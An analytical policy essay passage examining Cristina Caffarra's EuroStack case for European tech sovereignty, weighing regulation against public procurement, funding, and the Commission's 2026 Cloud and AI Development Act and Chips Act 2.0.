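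A broader claim is that Europe imports more than 80% of its digital technology. Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies the figure to "digital services, infrastructure, and IP" without naming a study. The figure appears to go back at least to the Commission's 2023 report on the state of the Digital Decade, the EU's set of digital targets for 2030. It is hard to interpret because calculating it requires deciding how much weight to give a patent relative to a data centre. It also covers all foreign suppliers, unlike the 83% that goes to American ones. Both figures are reasonable evidence that the dependence is large, but not of what causes it.

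### Insufficiency, distraction and compliance costs

Caffarra and her EuroStack colleagues make three different claims about regulation, and the evidence for one does little to support the others. The best supported is that regulation is insufficient. A proper test would be to check whether European companies grew in markets where rules had clearly lowered a barrier, but the DMA is too young to provide many such cases. The failure of the telecom operators' cloud plans is still good evidence that capital and demand can be missing for reasons that conduct rules do not address. Few defenders of the DMA would dispute this, so the claim challenges them less than Caffarra suggests.

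She goes further and blames Europe's weak position on a "singular obsession" with antitrust and regulation "at the expense of everything else". She would need to show that the money, staff or political effort that went into rules would otherwise have gone into building. Her own side's paper suggests otherwise. In it, Berjon and colleagues describe "substantial budgets" for European start-ups, a programme for digital deployment and a joint cloud project of several governments. They say these efforts had no market impact because officials approved projects slowly, awarded too little money and never required a product that anyone would buy.

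Chips are a similar case. The first Chips Act, in 2022, subsidised factories, but according to Blancato it produced no results because there was no strong market for their output. Blancato puts Europe's share of chip manufacturing at a stable 8–10% since the 1990s. So Europe did try to build while it was regulating, and much of that effort failed for reasons other than regulation. A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. The pitch paper argues that the platforms' public promises to comply reassured policymakers that a European alternative was not urgent, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

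The paper's third claim is that some regulation was too expensive for local technology companies, and that long regulatory disputes wore down small firms while the giants could wait. Testing this would require comparing compliance costs and growth for firms of different sizes, before and after a law took effect. The claim cannot apply directly to the DMA, whose obligations bind only gatekeepers. It is more plausible for the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google Play disappeared after the law took effect, and that half as many new ones entered. But the GDPR covers any company offering apps to people in Europe, so this does not show that European developers suffered more than their foreign rivals.

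Caffarra herself mostly criticizes how authorities have carried out the GDPR. In the 2025 essay, she calls its implementation "a disaster zone" and cites Mario Monti, a former competition commissioner, as saying that someone should mercifully kill it. Her later attack on the idea that Europe's problems come from having too many rules also fits poorly with the pitch paper's complaint about costs.

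She has said much less about the AI Act, which neither of her two main essays mentions. When she writes about AI in those essays, she worries that American companies own the chips, data centres and models, and will be able to set the terms on which Europeans use them. That argument would apply with or without an AI Act. Her judgement of the DMA does not apply to the AI Act, because the AI Act was never meant to open markets to new competitors.

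### Vestager, Bradford and the case for enforcing first

Margrethe Vestager, who ran EU competition policy for a decade, sees sovereignty differently. Caffarra quotes her as saying that Europe will never be self-sufficient in digital services, and that being sovereign means making your own decisions and being able to "afford to implement them". Her view is a serious one, since no country makes everything it needs. Even American technology companies rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. A European cloud giant might also treat its customers badly, so Europe would need rules and the will to enforce them whoever owned the infrastructure.

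Caffarra calls the point about self-sufficiency a straw man, because she wants only enough European capacity to offer alternatives for some uses. Her better reply rests on Vestager's word "afford". If European ministries run on American clouds and Washington answers fines with tariffs, enforcing European law becomes more expensive. European law also cannot stop the American government from giving orders to an American company. But the Commission fined Google in July 2026 despite the threat of new tariffs, so dependence has not yet made enforcement unaffordable. Even so, Vestager's definition gives Europe a reason to keep some alternatives.

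Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes that regulation caused Europe's lag. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she attributes the lag to a fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, a culture that punishes failure, and less success in attracting skilled migrants. European cloud providers lost half their market share before the DMA's obligations applied, which supports her view. The GDPR took effect during those years, but it also bound Amazon's European business.

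Bradford's argument is mainly a reply to people who want deregulation, and Caffarra agrees with much of it. She too blames fragmentation and scarce risk capital, and complains that European investors fund American ventures. But if Bradford is right, the "singular obsession" with rules cannot be the main reason for Europe's weakness, and spending less effort on enforcement would achieve little unless governments redirected it to integrating markets and making it easier to raise capital.

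Other defenders of regulation say enforcement has to come first, because new companies cannot grow while incumbents control access to customers. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, makes this argument about cloud services. In the institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, he accuses Amazon and Microsoft of using their dominance to "lock in customers, lock out competitors" and overcharge European businesses and governments.

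In EuroStack's pitch paper, Berjon and colleagues concede that antitrust and regulation "remain necessary", and give the example of messaging. Developers can build many great apps, but they will all fail if WhatsApp is closed and all European users are already on it. In such a market, money spent on building competitors is likely to be wasted until a regulator opens the dominant service.

The order matters less in the cloud, because a hospital can move its records to a European provider even if no other hospital does, whereas a messenger is useless without other users. A large customer that can afford to switch can therefore help a European cloud company grow before the Commission has finished dealing with AWS and Azure. Enforcement would still be needed later. According to the pitch paper, the most promising European start-ups end up as acquisitions or partners of large American companies.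 A government that finances such firms without stricter merger control may therefore end up paying for the growth of the companies it wanted to depend on less.

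## What Caffarra wants Europe to do: procurement, private capital and public money

Caffarra wants European governments and companies to buy more from European suppliers, and she wants those suppliers to attract more capital. She has changed her mind about how much of that capital should come from the state. Since 2025 her main proposal has been to redirect money that governments already spend on technology.

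### From public funds to public contracts

In April 2024 Caffarra clearly favoured public funding. She and Lane wrote that a European digital stack was a good candidate for EU money because many of its benefits would cross borders. They cited Francesca Bria's proposal for a €10 billion Digital Sovereignty Fund, which would combine grants with equity stakes. They also cited Bruegel's idea of an independent research agency with a €5 billion budget, modelled on the American ARPA agencies, which fund risky projects. They admitted that earlier EU investment programmes had fallen short, but thought Europe should "double down" now that it had more expertise.

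That August, in the essay with the castle comparison, Caffarra asked the state for "patient capital", money from investors who can wait many years for a return. In the January 2025 pitch paper, Berjon and colleagues used the phrase again and called for significant additional funding, new sovereign wealth funds and larger commitments from the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. They also wanted public bodies and European companies to be formally required to buy European for at least part of their needs.

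By March 2025, Caffarra's emphasis had shifted. In *Europe must bolster tech abilities, digital independence*, Caffarra (2025) described EuroStack as an industry-driven effort that did not focus on subsidies or state aid, though she still expected "sovereign funding" to play a key role as defence spending rose. She now wanted to give private companies incentives to buy European instead of requiring them to.

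In her October "small ball" essay, Caffarra wrote that she had "no faith" in the public sector's ability to deliver a roadmap for the industry. She accused the Commission of "spraying funds around without much to show for it" and predicted that with more demand "there will be no need for subsidies". Yet in her ProMarket column that autumn, she called for "major private/public investment programs" for chips, defence, connectivity and the entire digital stack.

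Most of these positions fit together if she objects to officials choosing the projects, and not to public money as such. Since the pitch paper she has wanted companies to decide what to build, with the state as a customer and perhaps a co-investor. But her prediction about subsidies is hard to reconcile with a public investment programme for chips. A software company can add a feature once a ministry has promised to buy it, but a chip factory costs billions before it sells anything, and promised orders may not be enough to finance it. Unlike the October essay, the pitch paper allowed for such differences. It proposed public funding for research in fields such as quantum communications, and incentives for private investment in 5G and fibre networks.

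The other version of EuroStack still relies heavily on public funding. A report that Bria led for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, estimates that Europe needs about €300 billion of investment by 2035, or roughly €30 billion a year. Caffarra's side has no comparable total. The pitch paper says only that funding needs will be "very significant", and her later texts focus on public contracts.

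### How reserved contracts would build an industry

Caffarra wants a law that reserves part of public technology spending for European suppliers. The contracts would give those suppliers predictable revenue, making it easier for them to raise private money for new capacity and features. She also expects suppliers to combine their products, because customers prefer an integrated package from Amazon or Microsoft to a dozen separate tools. Once better packages exist, private companies should start buying them too.

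In *By not controlling our critical digital infrastructure, we have ceded control*, an interview published by the European computing network HiPEAC, Caffarra says about €80 billion a year of public procurement goes to the United States. She says Europe should reserve 20–30% of it for European suppliers. That would be €16–24 billion a year, around two to three times what European cloud providers now earn in Europe. She does not give a source for the €80 billion or break it down into cloud services, software licences and other purchases.

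Caffarra wants European suppliers to go from 10–20% of the market in several segments to 30–40%. In the cloud market as Synergy measures it, going from 15% to that range would take another €9 to 15 billion in sales a year. The reserved contracts could cover this if most of them were for cloud services. In the wider market for cloud and software, European suppliers get at most 17% of the roughly €318 billion that companies spend each year, so reaching 30% would take at least another €41 billion, well above what the reserved contracts would bring. Both calculations assume that the market stops growing. Caffarra accepts that the public sector "is not enough" and that private customers have to move as well.

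Suppliers could also invest only part of the new revenue. If they put a fifth of it into data centres and software development, they would invest €3.2 to 4.8 billion a year, or €32 to 48 billion over ten years, compared with the €300 billion in Bria's report. Outside investors would have to provide most of the difference. They are more likely to do so if the contracts are long and the reserved share is certain, so the details of the procurement law matter a great deal to Caffarra's argument.

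Timing is also a problem. The pitch paper said that mandatory purchasing of European cloud services should begin as an alternative to the hyperscalers becomes available, but the October 2025 essay calls redirecting public spending the "starting point". Asked in effect what a customer could use instead of Amazon or Microsoft, Caffarra told HiPEAC that "we don't have one" and that Europe has "lots of bits and pieces". EuroStack is trying to fix this by cataloguing vetted European products and bringing customers together with groups of suppliers. It would be sensible to start with a small reserved share and raise it as the products improve. Stéfane Fermigier, a software executive on EuroStack's board, does speak of a "significant and growing share".

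The law would also have to define a European supplier. EuroStack proposes that the ultimate parent company should have its headquarters in Europe and be free of decisive outside control. The service should run mostly on open-source software, which anyone may inspect and modify, and European residents should operate it from within Europe. All data should stay in the EU, and most of the research and development on the core technology should take place in Europe. These tests would rule out an American company that merely opens a European subsidiary. They could also rule out European companies that depend on proprietary software, which would shift business among European firms.

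### Costs, protection and retaliation

The most obvious objection is that governments would pay more for worse services. If the European services cost 10% more, moving €16 to 24 billion of purchases would add €1.6 to 2.4 billion a year, in effect a subsidy, before any cost of switching. EuroStack's *Enough Contemplation, but also Enough Straw Mannerism*, an unsigned reply to critics from around mid-2025, says the idea is not "buy European whatever the cost". This is reasonable, but it weakens the mechanism, because if a ministry may reject a European offer as too expensive, neither suppliers nor their investors can count on the revenue.

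The same reply deals with the charge that EuroStack wants Europe to become self-sufficient. The Berlin Global GovTech Centre had warned that a separate European technology stack could cost trillions of euros. EuroStack calls this a "fantasy" that nobody is proposing, and wants only a gradual shift of perhaps 20–30% of annual public spending. A target of 30–40% of the European market would leave most of it to foreign companies. But the critics had some basis for the charge, because the pitch paper, while rejecting autarky, also proposed "aggressive rules" under which public purchases from non-EU suppliers would be "transitory" and come with transition plans. Caffarra's side has since moderated its position, which makes it easier to defend.

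Protection may also leave suppliers with little reason to improve. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, warns that companies insulated from global competition may become uncompetitive even if they grow large within Europe. Caffarra's limit of 20–30% reduces this risk, because suppliers that want to grow beyond the reserved share would have to compete for the rest. Letting several European firms bid for each contract would also reduce it. However, a supplier might be content with its protected customers, and the pitch paper sets no date for ending the preference. Caffarra wrote in 2024 about attaching conditions to industrial support. One way to apply that idea would be to withdraw the preference from firms that fail to win private customers.

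In *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, Meyers (2026) thinks that pushing European businesses from American products towards less capable European ones could also harm the wider economy by making those businesses less competitive. Favouring European technology is therefore a bet that suppliers will eventually gain more than their customers lose, so he prefers to limit rules that favour it mostly to public procurement. He also notes that comparable national schemes have led the largest countries to favour their own providers. If France buys French services and Germany buys German ones, no supplier gets the continental scale that Caffarra wants. She recognises this danger, and told HiPEAC that Europe's open procurement rules originally made sense because they stopped governments from buying only at home.

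Washington might retaliate against an explicit preference for European suppliers. Caffarra answers that "Americans do Buy American, the Chinese do Buy Chinese". That is a fair point about double standards, but it does not make retaliation less likely. A better argument is that dependence leaves Europe exposed whether or not it favours its own suppliers. Meyers illustrates the risk with an episode from June 2026, when the American government temporarily stopped the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its most advanced models. Reserving cloud contracts for European suppliers would have helped little in that case, because Europe is weak in cutting-edge language models.

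The record of earlier EU programmes supports Caffarra's distrust of official planning, though the pitch paper's figures are rough. Berjon and colleagues count about €150 billion of digital spending from the EU's pandemic recovery fund and more than €20 billion from other programmes. They write that the governments' joint cloud project consisted of 120 projects across 19 countries and spent nothing on physical infrastructure. They also say that 80% of the organisations that won awards were research institutions and universities. They conclude that half of the money was "burned" without improving the position of European suppliers, and that redirecting the rest could save over €100 billion before 2030. But half of the roughly €170 billion total is about €85 billion, so the promised saving seems to exceed the money left.

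They also judge the programmes by market impact, a goal that, by the paper's own account, officials had not set for any of the projects. The record is therefore good evidence against repeating such programmes, but weaker evidence against public investment in companies that already have products and customers. It also raises a difficulty for Caffarra's own remedy, because thousands of public bodies would have to write the tenders, judge which suppliers qualify and manage the switch to new suppliers, and she has little confidence in the public sector's ability to lead.

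### The Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission adopted part of this approach. Its *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) describes two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and the Chips Act 2.0, and strategies for open-source software and for digitalisation and AI in energy. The Chips Act 2.0 would connect chipmakers with customers in industries such as cars and defence, which resembles Caffarra's emphasis on demand. The open-source strategy encourages public bodies to be early buyers but does not oblige them to.

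CADA comes closest to her procurement proposal. Governments would have to assess how badly a foreign order to cut off a cloud service, or foreign access to its data, could harm each public activity. They would then assign the activity to one of four assurance levels. Blancato describes how American providers would fare at each level.

| Assurance level | Position of American cloud providers |
|---|---|
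| 1 | They would qualify |
| 2 | They could qualify through "sovereign clouds" in which a European partner holds the majority |
| 3 | They would not qualify unless the Commission grants an exception |
| 4 | Full European control required; covers about 1% of public-sector data |

The Commission expects the rules to exclude non-EU providers from between 1% and 10% of government cloud contracts, depending on how governments apply them. A 10% exclusion applied to the entire €80 billion in Caffarra's estimate would redirect €8 billion a year, half of her lower figure. The actual amount would be far smaller, because CADA covers only cloud computing, not all public technology spending. Meyers puts member states' agreements with the American cloud companies at €10.8 billion or more, 1–10% of which is roughly €0.1 to 1.1 billion.

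Blancato writes that the Commission left out an explicit Buy European mandate to avoid American retaliation, and that France wanted a European preference while Germany favoured a more open approach. The Commission justifies the exclusions as protection against security risks. Caffarra, by contrast, has written that her argument "is not even about the fear of a 'kill switch'" but about revenue and jobs in a major industry. A law based on security risk will reserve only as many contracts as security requires, even if European suppliers need more to grow.

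The reserved contracts may also be difficult for European companies to win. Providers at the highest levels would have to show that no foreign country or company controls the development of any of their software components. Meyers thinks few could do so today without significant work. When the Commission ran its own €180 million tender for sovereign cloud services, it found that every European firm needed hardware under foreign control. CADA relaxes the hardware requirement.

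Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. CCIA Europe's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) objects that it excludes trusted suppliers based on where they are headquartered and leaves customers with fewer products. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to preserve the status quo because it treats dependence as a matter of information security. CISPE, an association of cloud providers in Europe, welcomes the definitions at level 3 and above in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), but warns that companies could get round them through subcontractors. The small share of excluded contracts makes it hard to argue that the law as proposed would severely close the market.

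The package involves much less new public money than its headline figures suggest. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres), and €2 billion for open source. The total is €422 billion, more than Bria's €300 billion. But most of the figures are targets for total investment, with public funds meant to attract private capital. The main source of public money would be a proposed European Competitiveness Fund in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Meyers finds little new funding for chips and AI in the package.

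This mix of public and private money is close to what Caffarra asked for in autumn 2025, except that much of the private money could be American. CADA aims to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity by 2035 and would speed up permits in special zones. Blancato warns that without a European preference, those zones could strengthen the hyperscalers, which are already spending heavily on data centres in Europe. The pitch paper had objected to calling such centres "sovereign" merely because they are in Europe.

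Caffarra does not appear to have published a response to the package. Her earlier comments suggest she would have doubts about its spending on AI. In the ProMarket column she called the EU's gigafactories and its "Apply AI" plan for spreading the technology through industry "somewhat perplexing", without giving detailed reasons. In March 2025 she had warned that it would be a "grave mistake" for Europe to pin its hopes on AI alone, because its capabilities had eroded across the whole digital supply chain. But she does not reject all public support for AI. The pitch paper proposed a European language model with public and private backing.

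CADA is still a proposal, according to EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated on 18 November, and the Parliament and the member states' governments can change it. A week earlier, members of the Parliament said the law should help Europe's technology industry grow and compete globally as well as give Europe more control, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). That would bring the law closer to Caffarra's programme. But LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that the draft's advantage for European suppliers may disappear from the final text.
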